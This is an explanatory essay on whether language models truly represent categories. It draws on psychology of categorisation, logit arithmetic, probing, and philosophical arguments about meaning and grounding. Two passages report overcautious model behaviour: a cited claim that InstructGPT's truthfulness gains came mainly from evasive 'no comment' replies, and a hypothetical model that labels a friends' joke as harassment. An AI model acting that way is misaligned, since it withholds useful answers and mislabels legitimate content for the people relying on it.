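# Whether language models can be trusted to sort things into categories

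## What a category is and how a language model assigns one

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People also use these models to sort text, for example to separate abusive comments from merely rude ones, keep spam out of an inbox, or file thousands of survey answers by topic. The user gives the model a text and a question about it, and the model outputs a label.

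People disagree about what happens when a language model assigns a category to a text. Some think the label is only a likely continuation of the text, and that nothing in the model represents the category. Others think the model has internal states that represent categories such as "spam" or "bird", and that these states help produce the label. Still others think the question can be left open as long as the labels are right often enough. Judging between these views requires knowing what a category is and how the model gets from the text to the label.

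### What sorting demands

A category, such as "bird" or "harassment", groups many different items by a shared standard. Without that standard, a label could not be right or wrong. The items must also differ from one another. A filter that blocks exact copies of five known messages has only a list, which doesn't determine how to classify a sixth message. An item's category must also stay the same when only irrelevant details change. A spam message is still spam after the sender changes the recipient's name or moves a comma.

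In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that categories serve partly to let an organism ignore differences that don't matter to what it is doing, even though very fine distinctions would let it predict more about each thing it meets.

But which details are irrelevant depends on the standard, and people do not always share one. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes an experiment in which people read about an animal whose parents were zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of them said that it was really a zebra. That third apparently judged by parentage alone, while most of the others went by looks. So anyone who tests a sorter by changing a detail and checking the label must first decide which details should make no difference, which is itself a claim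 about the category.

### Definitions, prototypes and remembered examples

In the traditional account, the standard for belonging to a category is a definition, which lists features that every member must have and that together are enough to make something a member. Some categories work this way. A grandmother is the mother of a parent, and Hampton points out that white hair and home baking only make her a more stereotypical one. Most everyday categories are hard to define this way. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, uses the example of a dog. If a dog is defined as a four-legged animal that barks, the definition excludes dogs that have lost a leg or can no longer bark. All dogs breathe and have blood, but so do people, so these features are not enough to make something a dog.

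Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what holds such categories together if definitions do not. They took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty items in each, and had 400 students list the attributes of six items apiece, with a minute and a half per item. Four of the categories had only one attribute that belonged to all twenty items, and the other two had none. Even those attributes were not much use as definitions. People eat all fruit, for example, but they also eat bread. Instead, different attributes linked different items within a category, much as some members of a family may share a nose and others a chin without any feature being common to all.

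The overlap explains a second finding, about typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Rosch had 209 English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories on a scale from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021), which reused these ratings to test language models, reports that people ranked robins and canaries above penguins and emus as birds, and chairs and sofas above clocks and vases as furniture. The ratings also predict behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an atypical bird is one, and they learn typical members of a category sooner.

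Rosch and Mervis scored each item for family resemblance by giving each of its attributes one point for every item in the category that shared it, then adding up the points. They then ranked the items by this score and by typicality. The rank correlation between the two (1 would mean the same order) ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. For fruit the counts were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suspected that definitions seem so plausible because people who hear "fruit" think of oranges and apples, which do have a lot in common.

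Two accounts of categories explain results like these. On the prototype account, a person carries a summary of the category, something like its average or ideal member, and judges a new item by how closely it resembles that summary. On the exemplar account, a person remembers individual robins, ducks and penguins instead of a summary, and puts a new creature in the category whose remembered members it most resembles. Both accounts predict that people will rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, because a robin resembles both the summary and most of the birds a person remembers. Typicality ratings alone therefore provide little evidence for one account over the other.

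Typicality is different from membership. A penguin is an atypical bird but still entirely a bird. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains both in terms of how closely something resembles the category. Typicality rises continuously with resemblance, while membership depends on whether the resemblance passes a threshold. Robins pass it by a wide margin and penguins by a smaller one, so both count as birds. Hampton compares this to a teacher who can grade students by degrees of excellence and also pass or fail them on the same basis.

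### Unclear boundaries

If people sort by a cut-off, and the cut-off or their sense of resemblance shifts slightly between occasions, then they should disagree with each other about items near the cut-off and sometimes change their own answers. *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) found both. Thirty students decided, for each of 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, whether the first belonged to the second, and did so again some weeks later. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers the second time. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their own answers. Reversals on borderline items ran as high as 22%, according to *Nature of Categories*.

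When Hampton went back to these data twenty years later, he found that 324 of the 482 items he analysed had drawn a "yes" from between 5% and 95% of the students. (The lists held many doubtful cases, so this is not an estimate of how often ordinary sorting is doubtful.) After an adjustment for differences between the lists, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said "yes". But fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality would predict, and more people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton suggests that looks weigh more when people rate typicality, while what they know about an item's underlying nature weighs more when they decide whether it belongs. Resemblance therefore explains most of the variation, but it has to include more than appearance.

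Letting people say they are unsure does not seem to make their judgments about category membership more consistent. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 32 students. Half could answer only "true" or "false", while the other half also had a middle option for anything short of complete certainty. A week later everyone answered again. In the two-option group, 82% of the answers about category membership were unchanged, and consistency in the three-option group, calculated to be comparable, was 81%. The extra option did help with general knowledge questions, where it raised consistency from 82% to 90%. The groups were small, but the result on categories is what we would expect if people judge membership by a threshold, because a third option replaces one cut-off with two that are each as unsteady as the original.

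These findings affect how to grade a model's labels. A model that changes its answer about bookends is doing what the students did, but the students did not change their answers about chairs. Some items may have no correct label to grade against, only a range of human opinions.

### From a text to a printed label

A language model also turns something graded into a yes or no, and in its case we can follow the arithmetic. Suppose somebody types "Is an olive a fruit? Answer Yes or No."

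The software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. For example, Misra and colleagues noted that the model RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per token. At this stage, a token's list is the same whatever sentence the token came from.

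Next the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position in the text, drawing on the lists at other positions. The list for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. A chatbot's model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the question can draw on every token before it and can carry information about olives, fruit and the instruction to answer in one word.

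The model turns the last hidden state into a choice of token using a second table, the unembedding, which also has one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the hidden state by a token's list, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, and all its values are invented. If the hidden state is (3, 1), the unembedding list for "Yes" is (0.5, 0.6) and the list for "No" is (0.2, 0.8), then "Yes" has a logit of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.1, and "No" has a logit of 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4.

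To get probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Between these two answers, "Yes" gets

$$\frac{e^{2.1}}{e^{2.1}+e^{1.4}} = \frac{8.17}{8.17+4.06} \approx 0.67$$

or about 67%. Only the margin matters here, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, in this case 0.7. Logits of 12.1 and 11.4 would give the same 67%.

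The words "between these two answers" are needed because the model scores every token in its vocabulary. If *e* raised to each token's score added up to 40 across the vocabulary, "Yes" would have a probability of about 20% and "No" about 10%. The remaining 70% would go to other openings, such as "Technically" or "An".

In the last step, the software chooses which token to print. If the operator has set it to take the highest-scoring token, it prints "Yes" every time. If it instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and only the two answers are allowed, it prints "No" about one time in three. The random draw alone can therefore make the same model, with the same hidden state, label an olive differently on two runs.

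The 67% is the probability of a word. It doesn't mean that an olive is two-thirds a fruit, or that two in three people would call it one. Experiments are needed to find out whether the probability varies with anything about the category, and some models lean towards one answer word whatever the item.

### Prompting, training and probing

The easiest way to get a label is prompting, which means asking the model a question and taking its answer, as with the olive. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can use those instead of a generated answer. Misra and colleagues gave their models openings such as "A robin is a" and recorded the log probability of "bird". They kept the scored word fixed and changed only the item before it, partly because scoring the items themselves would have distorted the scores for words such as "ostrich", which the models split into pieces.

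Another way is to train the model for the labelling task. People label thousands of examples, and a developer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels. Often the developer also replaces the unembedding with a much smaller table that has one row per category, so that the model returns a score for each category, such as "spam" and "not spam", instead of a word. This may well give better labels, but they are weaker evidence about the original model, because the extra training could have created whatever distinction the classifier draws.

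With a probe, the researcher leaves the model as it is and reads the hidden states directly. A probe is a small classifier, often no more than a weighted sum, that somebody trains to recover a property from those lists of numbers. It can pick up differences that never reach the printed answer. Take the olive's hidden state of (3, 1) again, and suppose that the same question about a tomato produces (5, 4). With the unembedding lists above, the tomato's logits are 4.9 for "Yes" and 4.2 for "No". The margin is 0.7 for both items, and so is the chance of a "Yes" between the two answers, although the second number in the tomato's hidden state is four times the olive's. A probe that gives weight to the second number will tell them apart. (What it has then found is a further question, since a probe can latch on to surface marks that merely go with a category.)

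Probing requires access to the model's internals. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with the internal lists of more than forty models. They had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because their developers do not release those lists. Outsiders can do little more with such models than prompt them, so evidence about internals comes mostly from models whose developers have published them in full.

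All of these methods can yield a score for each item as well as a label, and researchers often grade the scores with a measure called AUC, for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three spam messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two legitimate ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The spam message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one legitimate message, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

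AUC measures only how well the scores rank the messages. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a filter that blocks everything above 0.5 then catches none of the three spam messages, when before it caught two. A classifier with a high AUC can therefore produce very poor labels if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

### Represented, expressed, accurate

Much of the argument over whether models "really" sort things runs together questions that need different evidence.

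A language model represents a category, in the sense used here, if it has an internal state that carries information about the category, that the model uses for that information, and that can be wrong. If a probe has a high AUC on examples it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that the model's internal state carries the information. Showing that the model uses the information requires a further experiment, such as altering the state and checking whether the model's label changes.

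The printed label does not necessarily express what the model represents. The choice between "Yes" and "No" depends on the hidden state only through the margin, and the hidden state can differ between fruit and non-fruit without changing the margin. A model could therefore, in principle, represent a usable distinction between the two and still print "Yes" for everything.

How accurate a label needs to be depends on its use. A mail filter that misses one spam message in ten is a nuisance, but a hospital could not accept the same rate from a system that picks out urgent messages for a nurse. A good score also doesn't show how the model assigns its labels. If every spam message in an inbox happened to offer a cruise, a model that reacted only to the word "cruise" would catch them all, but it would miss new spam that offered watches instead.

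## The view that model outputs are only patterns of token likelihood

According to the token-likelihood view, a language model completes "A robin is a" with "bird" only because that word is likely to come next, given the text the model learned from. On this view, nothing in the model represents birds, and nothing represents spam or harassment when a model labels a message with those words.

Some people hold this view because of how developers train models, others because of what it takes for a word to mean anything, and others because of how easily a model's answers change. Somebody could accept one of these arguments and reject the other two.

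### The argument from training

The best-known statement of this view's starting point is in *Talking About Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), who wrote that the only kind of question we can ask a model is how a fragment of text might go on. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" seems to be asking about history, but the model works out which words are likely to follow that string, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. So is "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle", and "the Shire" after a fragment about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed. The model does the same thing each time, even though it matters to us that Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the little star is just a line in a rhyme.

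Applied to labels, the argument goes like this:

1. Training adjusts a language model to do one thing, which is to estimate which tokens follow a text.
2. What a system does when it produces an output is whatever its training adjusted it to do.
3. So when a model prints "Yes" after "Is an olive a fruit?", the "Yes" answers the question "What comes next?"
4. "What comes next?" is a different question from "What is this?", and only an answer to "What is this?" applies a category.
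5. So the model has not applied a category.

The two questions in premise 4 are different. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* says that the whale is a fish, so a model that continues his chapter well should also call it a fish, even though that classification is wrong. Shanahan similarly argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

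But a system can predict the next word by working out what category something belongs to. Someone guessing the next word on the museum label beside a stuffed penguin may well do it by recognising the penguin. This makes premise 2, on which the argument depends, doubtful.

Kelly (2026), in the preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching*, responds to this view with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. We can ask what problem a system solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and what physical parts carry out those procedures. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, two programs could complete sentences like "A robin is a" in different ways. One stores every such sentence it has seen and looks up the ending. The other stores a few attributes of each animal and uses them to work out what kind of animal it is. As long as both guess right, their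 prediction scores are the same, but only the second program could classify an animal that it has read about but never seen classified. Kelly compares calling a model a "pattern matcher" to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true of every river but doesn't explain why a particular river runs where it does.

Kelly's reply shows only that we can't rule out learned categories on the basis of the training objective. It doesn't show that models have learned them, since training could also produce the program that looks up endings.

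Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give a different argument against premise 2. If we can say that a model only predicts tokens, we can also say that it only multiplies numbers. Anyone who prefers the first description because the model was trained to predict tokens should also count later training with other aims. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy as its makers reworked it for play. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have not reworked the base product for that use. Grzankowski and colleagues liken chatbots to Play-Doh because chatbots are trained further on human judgments of their answers.

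If a developer has trained a model on labelled messages to score them as spam instead of predicting a word, premise 1 is false of that model, because it was trained to match the labels. But we cannot tell from either training objective what procedure a model has learned. For example, the spam classifier may have learned only to react to the word "cruise".

Shanahan does not accept the conclusion. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he wrote that people had wrongly read him as claiming that models are "just" next-token predictors, and that he should have said we can "cast" many tasks as next-token prediction, not "reduce" them to it. He was concerned about words like "belief", which we ordinarily apply to creatures that can walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. Even in his 2022 paper, he allowed that a model encodes knowledge of the everyday world in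 the same sense as an encyclopedia does. A reader could agree with nearly all of this and still think that a model has an internal state for "fruit".

### Word statistics as the simpler explanation

Even if the training objective doesn't determine which procedure a model uses, we might have reason to think one is more likely than another. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, considers word statistics more likely. Her subject is understanding, which may demand more than sorting does, but her test for it is close to a test for representing a category. She argues that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its internal states help explain why it works as it does. It isn't enough for those states to carry information about meaning, because they could do so by accident.

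Titus thinks they do in language models. People use words systematically, so a word's meaning correlates strongly with how often it appears near other words. A model that tracks only these co-occurrences will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this explanation the Statistical Hypothesis and prefers it because it assumes less.

One of her examples is a well-known puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia later gave the problem to three older word models, each of which stores a single list of numbers per word. He averaged the lists for the words in the description and in each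 answer, then checked which answer's average was closer to the description's. All three models made the same mistake as people, and Bhatia suggested that human judgment might rest on a similar process.

Titus offers a simpler explanation, which is that descriptions like Linda's appear more often near "feminist" than near "bank teller". That alone would produce the result. When people judge how typical a feminist Linda is, they apply a property to a woman, so they need some idea of what would make somebody a feminist. The word models needed only information about which words tend to appear near each other.

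One reply is that a word's pattern of use in text is its meaning, or enough of it. Titus answers that this makes human understanding much poorer than it seems, since people can recognise dogs and bank tellers, not just the words for them. Grzankowski and colleagues expect the dispute to depend on how far one accepts that theory of meaning. But we can ask about sorting without settling it. If a model had a state that reliably grouped robins with penguins, and used that state to group them, this would be worth knowing about even if philosophers didn't call it meaning.

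The reply that Titus takes most seriously is that training for prediction might itself produce states that track meaning, because such states help with prediction. To check this, she says, a researcher can propose which internal variables a model uses, find candidates for them in the network, alter them, and see whether the output changes as predicted. She discusses one such study of BERT, an earlier language model, but is not persuaded by it, because that copy of BERT had been given extra training on hand-labelled sentences to make it detect the structure that the researchers then found. More generally, she says, such a study must show that meaning explains the model better than co-occurrence does.

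She also doubts that a chatbot's later training closes the gap. OpenAI reported that such training had about doubled the truthfulness of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Titus, nearly all the gain came from the model giving uninformative replies, such as "I have no comment", where it would otherwise have been wrong.

Titus's demand for a comparison is fair, but her own hypothesis must also be specific enough to compare. She counts the probability of the next word in a string among the statistics that a model may track. If any regularity in text counts, then a state that picks out birds could also count as "tracking statistics", since it helps to predict what comes after "penguin". No experiment could then distinguish her hypothesis from the view that models use categories. The two compete only if she means something narrower, such as tracking how often particular words appear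 near each other. Titus also acknowledges that she has not shown that models lack understanding. In 2023, she knew of no causal study of ChatGPT's internals and called for more such work.

### The argument from missing intention and contact

If an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", nobody has told us anything about a bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a model's sentences are in the same position. With one more premise, about labels, their claim becomes an argument about categories:

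1. A label applies a category only if it means something, so "bird" must be about birds.
2. A word means something on a given occasion only if its producer has the right intentions, or has learned what the word stands for through dealings with such things.
3. A language model has no such intentions and has had no such dealings.
4. So its labels mean nothing, and it applies no category.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim about intentions. In one of their cases, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most of us to judge that Sita said something false, even though her words have a reading that makes them true. So her intention must have settled what she said. Any word could have meant something else. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada,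 but in Britain it can also mean the storage space of a car.

On their account, these intentions needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a separate concept for each kind of bat, one of which explains why she spoke. This makes premise 3 partly a claim about what goes on inside a model. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that models cannot intend to refer to bats because they have had no causal contact with bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another reason, that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.

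That is true of the table in which the model first looks up its tokens, but not of its hidden states. In one of their own examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can. When the model reaches "bat", its hidden state can draw on "mammals" and "fly" in the question. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does separate the two senses of "bat". Their further argument, that any beliefs a model has must be about tokens because it learned only to predict tokens, repeats the argument from training and has the same gap.

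A better argument for this view is a thought experiment about a community whose writing has the same grammar and word patterns as English, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on that writing would have the same numbers inside it as one trained on English, and would give the same answers. So nothing in the model itself could make its word "bird" refer to birds.

Some philosophers would accept this and deny that it matters, because they think a word gets its meaning from the community that uses it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. A model might refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattiangadi and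 Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as the website did. If she used "Peano" to name her pet aardvark, she would not be referring to the mathematician. Who is right depends on how little can count as an intention, which neither side has settled.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has written for decades about the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how words come to be connected to what they refer to. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025) describes a category as something a creature learns by trial and error. The creature acts, gets corrected, and gradually learns to detect the features that separate members from non-members, so that it can do the right thing with each kind. A mushroom gatherer learns this way which mushrooms to leave alone. People can then learn more categories from definitions, if they already understand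 the words in them. Harnad thinks that as few as 1,000 words learned from experience might be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. A model that has only read text hasn't learned any words this way, so he says it is "cheating" with text written by people who have.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, put it more mildly. Models don't solve the grounding problem, they argue, but circumvent it by using writing that people have already connected to the world. They compare two ways in which a person in some situation *h* can arrive at claims about the world. The person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, or can prompt a model and interpret what comes out. They count the model's answer as sound when

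$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

This means that every claim the reader takes from the model is one that an ideally informed person could also draw from reliable writing. The condition doesn't require the model to have had any contact with the things it describes, so an answer about olives can meet it. However, a mistake that reliable sources share would also count as sound.

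Floridi and colleagues also consider a prompt that could come from people in different situations. A safe answer must be acceptable in all of them. A botanist and a cook might both type "Is a tomato a fruit?", and if their sources support opposite answers, a bare "Yes" is not safe for both. As in Hampton's zebra example, the difficulty is that people do not always share a standard.

This leaves premise 1, the weakest part of the argument, because a model's labels could be meaningless and still be right. A coin-sorting machine drops coins into the right tubes without meaning anything. If a spam filter returned 1 and 0 instead of "spam" and "not spam", its operator would lose nothing, because the operator decides what a 1 stands for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to saying this themselves. They write that we give a model's output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker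 produced it, and that we often learn something true as a result. Harnad agrees that a person can learn from a source that has no grounding of its own, such as a dictionary. Kelly's *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* also separates accuracy from grounding. An answer can be accurate because the model learned regularities that follow the facts, even if the process that produced it never went through the evidence.

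The lack of contact also matters less for some categories than for others. A model asked about a robin gets only the word "robin", but a model asked whether a message is spam gets the message itself. Training it on thousands of corrected labels even gives it trial and error with feedback, although Harnad would object that it still can't act on anything in the world. Harassment falls in between, because the model has the words that were sent but often not the history between the people involved.

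### The argument from changing answers

Models sometimes give different answers to what is really the same question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that this can happen whenever the software draws tokens at random. Sita may choose between several ways of giving directions, but they all express the same belief, whereas a model's possible answers may contradict one another. Kelly lists failures of another kind, in which performance on some reasoning tasks drops sharply after a change in surface features, and abilities that appear under one framing disappear under another. None of these authors uses the failures to argue that models lack categories, but the argument is easy to construct:

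1. Anyone who applies a category to an item gives the same answer however we word the question, as long as nothing relevant changes.
2. A model's labels change with the wording.
3. So the model is not applying a category.

Random sampling can change the label even when the wording and the hidden state stay the same, so label changes caused by sampling don't support premise 2. Label changes that come with a new wording are more serious, because the hidden state is then different too.

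Premise 1 is too strong. People also waver over whether things like bookends are furniture, and we don't conclude that they lack the category. A better premise would be that anyone who applies a category classifies its clear cases consistently. A model can meet that standard while wavering over bookends, but not if it stops calling a chair furniture when we rephrase the question.

Even this failure could have two different causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something in the model adds 1 to the margin of "Yes" over "No" for fruit and subtracts 1 for everything else, and that the wording of the question shifts the margin by the same amount for every item. If the wording adds 0.5, an apple has a margin of 1.5 and a hammer has −0.5, so the model labels both correctly. If a different wording subtracts 1.5, the apple has −0.5 and the hammer −2.5, so the model answers "No" for both. The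 apple is still 2 points above the hammer, so the model still has a usable distinction, but a general lean towards "No" hides it.

If new wordings instead put hammers above apples about as often as below them, and did the same with other clear cases, we would have little reason to think the model was applying a stable standard. So we can't conclude from a count of changed labels alone that the model has no category. We also need to know whether the scores moved together or changed order. Either kind of change can let a rephrased threat through a filter, but an operator can correct a consistent shift in scores more easily than a failure to distinguish threats from other messages.

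### What each argument predicts about a model's internals

The argument from training makes no prediction by itself, because a model could learn to predict tokens with or without states that stand for categories. If we read "statistics" narrowly, the Statistical Hypothesis predicts that whatever separates fish from other things inside a model comes from the words that appear near "fish". Whales should then be a hard case, because people write about whales and fish with many of the same words, such as "sea", "swim" and "fins". If a model still kept whales apart from fish, and used that distinction when it answered, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

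Harnad's argument implies nothing specific about a text-only model's internals. He thinks such a model lacks a history of dealing with birds, so even a clear internal state for "bird" would be one more pattern drawn from other people's text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more testable claim, that a model's numbers for "bat" do not distinguish the animal from the equipment. If researchers found separate states for the two, and showed that switching one for the other changed what the model went on to write about bats, that reason for denying models intentions would fail, although the thought experiment about the other community would still stand.

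The argument from changing answers is the easiest to test. If there is no category behind the labels, no internal state should separate clear members from clear non-members in the same way across wordings, so a probe trained on hidden states from one wording should do little better than guessing on another. If the probe still worked when the printed labels changed, the problem would be in how the model turns its hidden states into answers.

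## The view that models represent categories internally

People who think language models represent categories believe that when a model completes "A robin is a" with "bird", an internal state standing for birds is part of the reason "bird" gets a high logit. Training could well produce such a state, because a model that can tell which words name birds can make good predictions about nests, eggs and feathers in sentences it has never seen.

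### What makes an internal state a representation

Many philosophers say that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat meets all three conditions. It bends as the room gets warmer, so it carries information about the temperature. The thermostat uses that information, because the strip turns off the heating once it has bent far enough. The strip can also be wrong, since holding a candle next to it turns off the heating in a cold room. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information, so on this account the rings don't represent its age.

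The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these requirements into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). One test probes a hidden state for a property, another alters the state to see whether the output changes accordingly, and a third checks whether the state can misrepresent. To pass the third, a model put into the state that normally goes with one property, while the text has another, should continue as if the text had the first.

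Suppose a probe separates birds from fish in a model's hidden states. A researcher alters the hidden state for "robin" until the probe classifies it as a fish, then asks the model how robins breathe. If the model answers "through gills", the state passes all of Harding's tests. If it answers "through lungs", the probe has found something the model doesn't use to answer this question.

This standard is low enough that a thermostat meets it. Someone could hold that a model represents birds and still agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the word "bird" means nothing when the model uses it.

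In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a whole language model represents and gives a different answer. He treats the model like a city map, as something people use to learn about something else, and considers several things that might determine what a map represents. One is likeness, but an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Another is the user's intention, but someone who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, not turning it into a bad map of Brussels. A third is the norms for using the map, which its makers or an established practice can set.

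Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions, and that the model's makers construct this class. The makers remove duplicates, blacklisted words and low-quality pages from the training text. Later they train the model to write answers that score highly with a second model, which is trained on human feedback.

If he is right, a model that prints "harassment" is giving a sample of what an appropriate reply would look like, and this changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a developer has trained a model to be very cautious, and it labels a joke between friends "harassment". The label may be exactly the kind of reply the developer wanted, even though the joke isn't harassment.

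But Ruyant's proposal doesn't rule out internal states that represent categories. A model could represent appropriate writing as a whole while one of its states represents birds, just as a map can represent Lisbon while one symbol on it represents a metro station. We have to look inside the model to find out whether it has such states.

### Categories as directions

Most research on the inside of models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's hidden states encode concepts as directions. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as the coordinates of a point. Adding a fixed list of numbers to it moves the point in a fixed direction. If the hypothesis is true of "female", for example, adding one particular list makes a hidden state "more female" whatever else the text is about.

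Earlier work made this precise for contrasts that come with pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Many categories have no such pairs. For example, no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to these categories.

They start from the calculation in the olive example, written out for the whole vocabulary instead of just "Yes" and "No":

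$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

Here λ(x) is the last hidden state for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding list for the token y. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Adding a list of numbers, *v*, to the hidden state changes the logit of each token y by *v*·γ(y), whatever the text was. So the effect of any given *v* on the logits depends only on the unembedding table.

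Park and colleagues then change the coordinates. They subtract the average unembedding from every token's list, and stretch or squeeze the space until the lists vary by the same amount in every direction, which is called whitening. A matching change to the hidden states keeps all the probabilities the same. They chose these coordinates because the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and French or English, should then be at right angles.

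In these coordinates, a direction represents a contrast such as male to female if a push along it makes the female words more likely relative to the male ones and leaves independent contrasts unchanged. For example, a push towards "female" makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it doesn't make the French word "roi" more likely relative to "king".

This extends to "is an animal". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rescaled lists are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "robin" and (0, 0) for "rose". The vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with "dog" and "robin" and 0 with "rose". Adding it to the hidden state raises the logits of both animals by 1, so the margin between them stays the same, and leaves the logit of "rose" unchanged. Park and colleagues require the margin to stay the same because a vector that also favoured "dog" over "robin" would partly be a vector for "is a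 mammal".

They prove that if a perfect vector for "animal" exists, every animal word has the same inner product with it, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". In Hampton's terms, this would be membership without typicality. They expect training to produce only an approximation, with the inner products clustering around the same value.

Park and colleagues also use the shared inner product to give the vector a length, which a direction alone lacks. They choose the length so that its square equals the shared inner product. The animal vector (1, 0) already meets this condition. The vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), which has a squared length of 2 and an inner product of 2 with "dog" and 0 with the other two words. The vector for "bird" is (1, −1).

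Once vectors have lengths, we can combine them. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a solid shape whose corners are the vectors for those alternatives. With four corners, the shape is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.

Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives (0, 1), the refinement that turns "animal" into "mammal". This refinement is at right angles to the animal vector because 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Adding only the refinement to a hidden state raises "dog" by 1 and lowers "robin" by 1, but it doesn't favour animals over roses on average. Park and colleagues prove that, with perfect vectors, the difference between a subcategory's vector and its parent's vector is always at right angles to the parent's vector.

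### The test on WordNet

To see whether real models come close to this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. Its entry for "mammal", for example, falls under the one for "animal". The researchers kept every entry with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

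For each category, Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70% of its words and checked it on the other 30%. On their scale, a word that belongs to the category should score about 1 and a random word about 0. For most of the noun categories, the held-back words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the table so that each word had another word's numbers, the held-back words scored close to 0 as well.

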